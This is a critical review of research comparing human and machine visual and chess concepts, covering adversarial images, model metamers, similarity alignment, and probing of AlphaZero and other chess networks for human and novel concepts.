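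Some trials used the stronger alterations and offered only wrong answers. A viewer might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration only degraded the picture, viewers would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted class significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage).

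In other trials the right answer was available, and the control was the same alteration turned upside down, so that it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the photograph. People made more mistakes with the aligned version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Its experiment has the same design and participant numbers as the 2018 one, so this is probably the same data and not a replication. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make them.

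With unlimited time, 50 other people misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures of cats and dogs, against 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the alterations may have covered up useful details. That objection doesn't apply to the airplane trials, because they had no right answer.

### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to guess, with no time limit, what label a machine had given each picture. Their eight experiments involved 1,800 people and five published sets of adversarial images. Some images were abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had refined until a network labelled them "bagel" or "pinwheel". Others looked like television static, or were visibly altered digits, photographs and 3D objects.

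The paper mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and around 90% in most of the others. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how often people agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, a random guesser expects one match. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people matched the network:

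| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 pictures for a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
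| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance throughout, but none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on even half of the pictures. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one that looks like a chainlink fence and that the network called "chainlink fence".

Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers harder to rule out. For example, for a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. On ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance is 25%. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels. People seem to have used colour and outline to eliminate unlikely answers, without seeing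 anything that singled out a volcano. On new static-like images that the researchers generated, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

One experiment used images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on these more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were hard. Networks can therefore share patterns that people cannot use.

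Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail on some images, but argued that these failures might reflect the limits of eyesight more than differences in concepts. If an alteration is too faint for the retina to detect, failing to see it is not evidence of how a person classifies objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, and that people notice these changes but do not treat them as a reason to change the label.

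Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A standard classifier can't make that distinction because it must choose from its list of labels, so some of its bizarre answers may come from the form of the task. That would explain why a network calls a golden blob a bagel, but it doesn't explain the labels it gives to static in which people recognize nothing.

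### Changes of two brightness steps

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint alterations again, this time with unlimited viewing. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, so that its visible content could not favour either answer. In one experiment with 389 people, the two versions were altered towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would have chosen the same one for both questions.

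People's choices changed with the question they were asked, in the direction the networks predicted. Across alterations of 2 to 16 brightness steps, they chose the targeted version an average of 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 steps, people chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it on 85.3%. Two other experiments of similar size, with different comparison images, also found a small but statistically reliable effect.

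These results suggest that at least some of the patterns described as invisible to people do affect human perception and carry a trace of the same meaning, although the two-point shift appears only when nothing else in the picture can determine the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both people and networks pick up subtle statistical regularities of natural images. They also used groups of networks to make their alterations, which favours patterns that many networks share. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that a cat altered towards "dog" looked less dog-like to them when they used fewer networks. People might not respond at all to an alteration that exploits the quirks of a single network.

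### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which outline and surface texture point to different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by the outline, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture. Both cues are visible and familiar, so the difference is in how much weight people and networks give each one.

Image networks differ in how much they rely on shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up its output from small patches of the image, with a self-attention network, which can combine distant parts at every layer. Both were about 86% accurate on ImageNet, but on a test of shape bias the convolutional network scored 41.7% and the self-attention network 46.9%. The researchers then used each network to alter the same photographs and asked 396 people which version looked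 more like the target class. People tended to choose the self-attention network's version, in which the alterations followed the edges of objects more closely. Greater reliance on shape may explain the preference, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

### Different pictures that a network treats alike

An adversarial example changes a network's output although people see nearly the same picture. Conversely, model metamers are pictures that look entirely different to people but produce nearly the same activations in a network. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

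To make a model metamer, a researcher feeds a natural photograph into a network and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image produces almost the same activations at that layer. Later layers then receive nearly the same input for both images, so the network gives both the same label. If the network discarded only the information that people discard, a person should recognise the object in the new image too.

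In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. People often could not recognise metamers made from a network's late layers, even though the network classified them like the original photographs. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but did not remove the gap between people and the network. Ilyas and colleagues made similar images as controls by matching an ordinary classifier's activations.

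Metamers show that a network's high accuracy on photographs does not determine where its categories end. Its "dog" category may include real dogs and also a vast range of images that no person would call a dog. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks often failed to recognise a given network's metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, which counts against reading metamers as evidence that networks share a non-human concept.

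### Choosing the odd one out

Labels give little information about how a person or a network relates one object to another, so researchers often use the odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million such choices from more than 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

A network can take the same odd-one-out test without being trained on it. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. The researcher computes how similar the network's activations are for each pair of pictures, and the network's answer is the picture left out of the most similar pair. If the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and car, and 0.2 for dog and car, the odd one out is the car. To compare the network's answers with people's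 choices, the researcher can turn the similarities into a probability for each answer by scaling each one, raising e to that power, and dividing by the sum of the three results.

Researchers can also use the choices to work out what the judgements depend on. They give each object a short list of numbers and adjust the numbers to predict the choices as well as possible. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) used a version fitted to human choices, with 66 numbers, or dimensions, per object. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) fitted dimensions to people's choices and to an image network's simulated choices. Human choices depended mainly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The network also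 used such dimensions, but gave more weight to visual properties such as colour and texture. Many of its dimensions seemed easy to name, but when the researchers compared them directly with the human ones, they found substantial differences in what the dimensions responded to.

This difference involves little that people lack, since people can also sort objects by colour and texture when asked.

### Retraining on human judgements

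Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They first adjusted one network, the teacher, to predict human odd-one-out choices. They then used the teacher to simulate human judgements for a much larger set of images, and fine-tuned other networks to match them. The retrained networks matched human judgements more closely at several levels of detail, from distinguishing members of one category to separating broad categories. They also performed better at learning new categories from a few examples and on images unlike their training data.

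Some of the remaining mismatch may come from treating similarity as fixed, regardless of context. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without further context, a network may choose the dog, because the other two are vehicles. People who also saw a picture of a deer chose the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

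Born and colleagues model this by making similarity depend on the context picture *c*. The similarity between two pictures with adjusted activations *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ is *x*ᵢᵀ*A*꜀*x*ⱼ, where *A*꜀ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. The matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the context picture shows a deer, for example, it might stretch directions that separate animals from other things. Including context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored it, and helped both ordinary networks and those that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained.

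### Changing the training task

Two 2026 studies brought networks closer to human similarity judgements without training on those judgements. Mehta and Bonner did it by training networks from scratch on eight broad classes instead of the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog. To create the broad classes, they took an existing network's activations for all the ImageNet training images, found the direction along which the activations varied most, and split the images in half along it. Splitting them along the next two directions as well gave the eight classes.

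One study ranked pairs of objects by how dissimilar they were for a network and for people, then correlated the two rankings. A simple network trained on eight classes matched people better than the same architecture trained on 1,000, and better than every larger pretrained model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The eight-class network came closer to the human pattern for 82% of the individual objects. Networks trained on coarse labels with 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, also matched people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

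The choice of classes matters as well as their number. A network trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched brain recordings worse than an untrained network did. Training on eight handmade classes, each a combination of natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor, again matched similarity judgements better than training on 1,000 classes. Much of the mismatch in similarity depends on what a network is trained to distinguish, and ordinary classifiers may look less human partly because they are trained to separate things that people group together.

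The measure favours this result to some extent. Human judgements in THINGS divide sharply into broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and the coarse networks reproduce those divisions. The broad groups also affect the scores for single objects, because each object is compared with all the others. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people also recognise much finer categories, which networks cannot learn from eight classes.

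Demircan and colleagues instead trained a model on thousands of small sorting problems, such as picking out small animals. The model had to work out each problem from a short series of examples with feedback. It learned a linear map that recombined the activations of an image network, which itself stayed fixed. For all four image networks they tried, the recombined activations predicted people's THINGS choices better than the original activations did. In most comparisons, they also predicted those choices better than activations from a control model that practised the same problems without having to work out each one afresh.

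A linear map can strengthen, weaken or mix what the activations contain, but it can't add information about the picture. Part of the gap in these networks therefore came from how they weighted information they already had. However, the sorting problems came from features of CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, so human concepts could also have entered through those captions. Mehta and Bonner's main labels also came from networks trained with human captions or labels, but labels derived from DINOv3, which learns from images alone, gave similar results.

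### Mistakes on degraded photographs

A network can agree with people about similarity and still fail on different pictures than they do. In *Do machines fail like humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of networks and people on photographs degraded by blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions. They grouped the 65 conditions by how far human accuracy fell, because a given setting of blur may be much harder for people than the same setting of contrast. They left out the hardest group, where people were only guessing.

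The comparison between networks and people used two measures. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures, and misclassification agreement measures whether they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Agreement between people is the standard, since a network can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.

On mildly degraded pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, which use self-attention, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On badly degraded pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that reliance on texture may explain this pattern, because mild distortion leaves texture and shape indicating the same object, while heavy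 blur removes the texture. They did not test this explanation directly.

Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, were the most consistently human-like. For some mild distortions, several networks agreed with people on wrong labels nearly as often as people agreed with each other, so some cues mislead both. But no network came close to human levels of agreement overall. The comparison included only four people per distortion condition, and its networks are several years old, so it cannot show whether the newest models have narrowed the gap.

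## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Unlike image classifiers trained on human labels, AlphaZero's chess network had no human data to learn human concepts from. McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its activations. Their study is the strongest evidence against the idea that a network trained without human data will develop non-human concepts.

### Turning chess concepts into numbers

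McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are scores, such as mobility, which depends on how many squares a player's pieces attack.

Conventional chess programs contain many such functions. The researchers took 93 from Stockfish 8. These are versions of 13 basic scores (material, king safety, threats, mobility and so on) for each side and each phase of the game. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts themselves. These are mostly more specific and include forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king.

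The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each position, the researchers computed the concept's value and recorded the network's activations. The network has 20 layers, each with 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 in all. A probe for a numerical concept is a weighted sum

*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *z* is the list of activations at one layer. The researchers chose *w* and *b* to make the squared error small, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations.

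On 30,000 new positions, they scored each numerical probe by

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe gives 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the true values and their mean add up to 8, so *r*² is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94. A probe that always gave the mean would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

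The board determines the value of every concept, so the network can't add information about a concept, only make it easier to extract. For example, whether a player can capture the enemy queen depends on how several pieces stand in relation to each other, which a weighted sum of the raw board can't compute. If a weighted sum of a later layer's activations can, the network has computed some of those relationships.

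### What, when and where

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer of many versions of the network, saved over its million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores against training step and layer in what–when–where plots, where layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is the untrained network. Probes fitted to random labels scored zero at every layer and training step plotted.

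Many concepts had low scores on the raw board and in the untrained network, and their scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. The scores then rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off after about the tenth. One of the more complex concepts is Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other scores. McGrath and colleagues could predict it with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots.

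Another concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player to move passed. The probe's accuracy for this concept rose through all the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search. It could have learned to do this by being trained to match the search's move probabilities.

The matches for check and checkmate are less surprising, since the rules of chess define both and any strong player has to detect them. The matches for king safety and the total score are better evidence, because the rules don't mention these concepts and people developed them from experience.

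### From concepts to the network's forecast

McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, using the concepts to predict the network's forecast of the result. The simplest version used only the difference between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They multiplied each difference by a weight, added the results, and squeezed the total into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn: about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

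They repeated this with six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material and space had a detectable weight after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did not have one until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable. These results are still correlations, but they connect the concepts to the network's outputs.

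Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions by studying AlphaZero's games before he saw the other results. The games were between versions from different points in training, with 100 games for each pairing. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought AlphaZero improved mainly in king safety.

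### A different route through the openings

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves suggests that it did not repeat the history of human chess, even if it learned human concepts in roughly the order that a beginner does. McGrath and colleagues compared the network's probabilities for White's first move with recorded human games since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a choice. An entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2 to the power *H* moves.

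| First moves | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | about 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | about 4 |

At first, people almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they slowly tried more openings. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because an untrained network starts with no bias toward any move, the training games included deliberate randomness, and the archive contains only 135 games from before 1800, mostly by fairly expert players.

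AlphaZero's opening preferences also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies at the third move, the Berlin defence (a knight move) and a pawn move. Many players now consider them equally good, but for many years people thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while two others gave the pawn move nearly as much. Because preferences vary this much between runs, a difference from human history is not evidence of non-human concepts.

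### Concepts that became harder to read

Contrary to the usual pattern, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations during training, then became harder. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

At least three explanations are possible. The network may compute these scores in its early layers, use them and then discard them. It may keep them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Or its own evaluation of threats and material may have moved away from Stockfish's.

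Two details make a fairly ordinary version of the third explanation plausible. First, more specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen, remained easy to read from the network, so AlphaZero and Stockfish may differ in how much weight they give each threat. Second, Stockfish's material score counts pieces but also adjusts for the position. When McGrath and colleagues tested a simple piece count, the difference between the two sides became easier to read in deeper layers.

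The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score also had an ordinary explanation. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search automatically continues through exchanges, so its scoring function does not need to anticipate the capture. AlphaZero's network does, because its search may stop partway through an exchange. The researchers suggest that the errors come from this difference in how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search.

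A few concepts were hard to read at every stage, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's bishop. Most of these concepts involve pawns, and the difficulty may come from the probe, because the penalty on its weights makes it harder to add up information from many squares.

### Chess960 and the later layers of a transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, interpret a similar loss of readability much more dramatically. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that other researchers had trained to play at grandmaster level without search. It learned from the judgements of a strong chess engine rather than by self-play. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts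 (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge).

A standard linear probe was 70% to 85% accurate in the early layers and 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network thinks less like a human as it gets better at chess. But they compared layers within one trained network, which doesn't show what happens as a network gets better. The last layers have to produce a move and may no longer need a general description of the position. McGrath and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of the same network and found that most concepts became easier to detect as play improved.

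The high scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret, because those layers are close to the raw board and the study's main results do not include an untrained network for comparison. A more flexible probe could in principle have recovered concepts that the later layers store in a more complicated form. But the one in the study did worse than the linear probes even on standard positions, so its failure is only weak evidence that the later layers lack those concepts.

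The study's other test used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game. The rules and strategic principles stay almost the same, but memorised openings are useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then took probes fitted to standard chess and tested them on these positions. The most accurate type of probe gave these results:

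| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10% to 20% and attribute it to memorised patterns. However, the drops across all three types of probe range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Accuracy remained well above 50% for the two types of linear probe.

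Memorisation probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, since the network itself plays much worse at Chess960. But the probes had also been fitted only to standard positions, which may account for some of the drop. Fitting new probes to Chess960 positions did not help, and for several concepts it lowered accuracy further. That could reflect a shortage of data, since there were only 240 examples for 1,024 activations. The results suggest that the network's version of these concepts depends partly on familiar positions, a weakness human players might share to some degree, but they do not show that the network replaced the concepts with non-human ones.

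### What a list of human concepts leaves out

A more basic limit of the AlphaZero results is that probes measure how much of a given human concept is present in the network, without showing what share of the network such concepts make up. Each probe used a small share of the 16,384 activations in a layer, so all 209 probes could succeed even if most of the layer did something that nobody has named.

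The levelling-off after the tenth layer makes this a practical concern. McGrath and colleagues say that the later layers may be choosing moves or computing features that are not on the researchers' list. They conclude that the list covers only the earlier layers and that understanding the rest will require new techniques. The study is also limited by its positions, which all came from human games. AlphaZero's own games may reach kinds of positions that human games rarely do, and any unusual concepts might matter most in those positions.

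A successful probe may also have detected some other property of the position that nearly always accompanies the human concept. Researchers usually test for this by changing only the concept and observing the effect, but this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook, and the rook could capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so the change affects both the threat to the queen and the safety of the king. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

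To look beyond their list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't need concepts specified in advance. It approximates the 256 activations for each square as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, called factors, with no negative weights. They used 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, for a total of 720.

Some factors had clear meanings. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away, and later layers extended the range. Another, in the third layer, tracked how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues note that the number of factors may be wrong, or a factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers. Superposition is another possible reason, since 36 factors cannot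 separate hundreds of overlapping features. Some unexplained factors could represent unfamiliar concepts, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that they do. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a separate search for such concepts.

Newer tools can separate many more features. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) applied one of these tools, a transcoder, to MAIA-3, a transformer that predicts human moves. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces a layer's computation using a few active features at a time. Because MAIA-3 represents each square separately, they could see which square had activated a feature. Some features that looked meaningless across a whole board became clear once they knew the square.

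The paper describes 38 features, chosen by their position in an arbitrarily ordered list. It marks six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable. The rest include a knight pinned by a bishop, a king in danger of checkmate on its back rank, and an empty square next to a rook in the corner. The empty square is easy to describe, but no chess book would treat it as a concept.

This success rate is high, but the test was easy because MAIA-3 learned from human games and would be expected to have human concepts. Monroe and colleagues also chose the fourth and fifth of its eight layers partly because early checks suggested they were the easiest to interpret. The same paper describes a much stronger network, trained on an engine's self-play games, whose features would be a better test.

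Even in MAIA-3, stronger play seems to depend more on deeper layers. The network takes a skill rating as an input, so researchers can change its playing strength without altering its weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating from 700 to 2500 and switched off the attention heads, which combine information from different squares, one at a time. For knight moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers. The shift was smaller for other moves but occurred for every type tested, including blunders. Most of the shift came from deeper heads that contributed little at low ratings. A list of features from two middle layers may therefore describe the network's weaker play better than its stronger play.

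## Chess concepts in AlphaZero that human games do not show

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts without starting from a list of human ones. They extracted candidate concepts from its choices of moves, discarded those that seemed useless or familiar, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best chess players. Their journal article came out in March 2025, but many of the details are in a longer preprint from October 2023, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

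### Comparing the chosen line with the rejected ones

Before each move, AlphaZero's tree search examines many sequences of moves by both players and chooses the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept often explains this choice and that the network represents the concept as a direction in its activations. If so, comparing the activations for the chosen sequence with those for a rejected one should reveal the direction.

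Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at one layer after *t* steps of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations after *t* steps of a rejected line. The method looks for a list of weights *v*, one for each activation, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t* up to *T*.

The product *v* · *z* is a weighted sum of the activations and measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. As with the chess probes, keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

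Suppose a layer has three activations and the lines are two steps long. The chosen line gives (3, 1, 0) and then (4, 0, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 0) and then (2, 3, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition, since 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The weights (1, 0, 5) also satisfy it, but the 5 does not affect the comparison because the third activation is the same in both lines at each step. These weights are ruled out because their size is 6, while the size of (1, 0, 0) is 1.

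As printed, the problem has a trivial answer, because a list of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible size. The version actually used presumably required a minimum gap between the two lines or excluded zero in some other way.

Many directions can fit a single pair of lines by chance, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later and required the same direction *v* to satisfy all the comparisons. They looked five or ten steps ahead. They ignored rejected lines that AlphaZero rated about as highly as the chosen one, because there was no clear preference to explain. When the point of a line is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

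Schut and colleagues first applied their approach to known concepts to check that it finds real ones. For simple concepts, such as whether a queen is on the board, about ten examples were often enough to find a good vector. When they pushed the network's activations along vectors for known strategic themes, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This intervention shows that the network can use vectors for human concepts when it chooses a move, which the probes in the earlier AlphaZero study could not show. It does not show the same for the new concepts.

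To find new concepts, the researchers needed positions where AlphaZero's play depended on something hard to learn. They selected 3,974 positions from its games against itself where the final network and an earlier version chose different moves. The earlier version was already very strong, only 75 points below the final one on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

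Many of the resulting vectors described familiar concepts or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. The first filter tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where the chosen line satisfies the vector's conditions. As the student, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

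This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the 20% requirement for the student, so many candidates may have been removed because no saved version was weak enough on the concept to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn it.

Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved far more on unseen prototypes than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit came from the prototypes being good general training material.

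The second filter compared each vector with human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They tried to rebuild the vector *v* from the first *k* directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero directions),

where the error is the squared distance between *v* and the best reconstruction. They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

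The novelty test somewhat favours AlphaZero's games. The concept vectors came from positions in those games, so directions from the same games would probably fit the vectors better than directions from human games, even if the underlying ideas were familiar to people. The test also depends on the positions people reach rather than the ideas they have, and a grandmaster may understand a plan well but rarely get the chance to play it.

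### What the rank of a layer can show

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing ranks. The rank of a collection of activations is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. They took 17,184 positions from each source, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

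| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board and game information) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into one part that proposes moves and another that predicts the result. At this layer, activations from AlphaZero's games have 412 more independent directions than those from human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues use the number of independent directions, called the rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. They point out that the rank of the inputs is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions do not simply reflect more varied boards.

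That argument is only partly convincing. Input rank is a weak measure of variety because two collections of positions can use the same pieces on the same squares in very different combinations, and the network responds to combinations. AlphaZero's games also tend to be longer, and the researchers started them from many openings to make them diverse.

Rank is also a limited measure of concepts because a direction that appears faintly in one position counts as much as one that dominates thousands. With superposition, a single concept need not correspond to a single independent direction. The higher rank of AlphaZero's games also does not mean that they contain every direction found in human games. And both sets of positions passed through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison does not show how people represent them. The result was a reasonable guide to where to look for concepts that machines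 have and people lack (M−H), but it is weak evidence that any exist.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the study that illustrates a surviving concept, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a square near the centre, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the middle of the board. AlphaZero chose g5 (9.Bg5), a more advanced square where the bishop attacks a knight.

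Black can chase the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster wanted. Each side has made one extra move, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that Black's h-pawn, which will later help shelter the king, is one square further forward.

That pawn matters in one continuation. Black castles to protect the king, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen ends up on d4. Black then moves a knight, exposing the queen to attack by a bishop. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to bring out pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White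 stands better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square.

Schut and colleagues think the planned long-term queen sacrifice is the part that may be new. In the main line in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, there is no sacrifice because Black exchanges a pair of knights first, and White ends up slightly better. The sacrifice comes from a side line that Black could avoid, although their journal article gives the impression that AlphaZero expected to sacrifice the queen.

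After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained it in ordinary chess terms without relying on the sacrifice, saying that a pawn on h6 gives White's advancing pawns something to attack. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's plan to push the b-pawn in front of White's own king "not natural".

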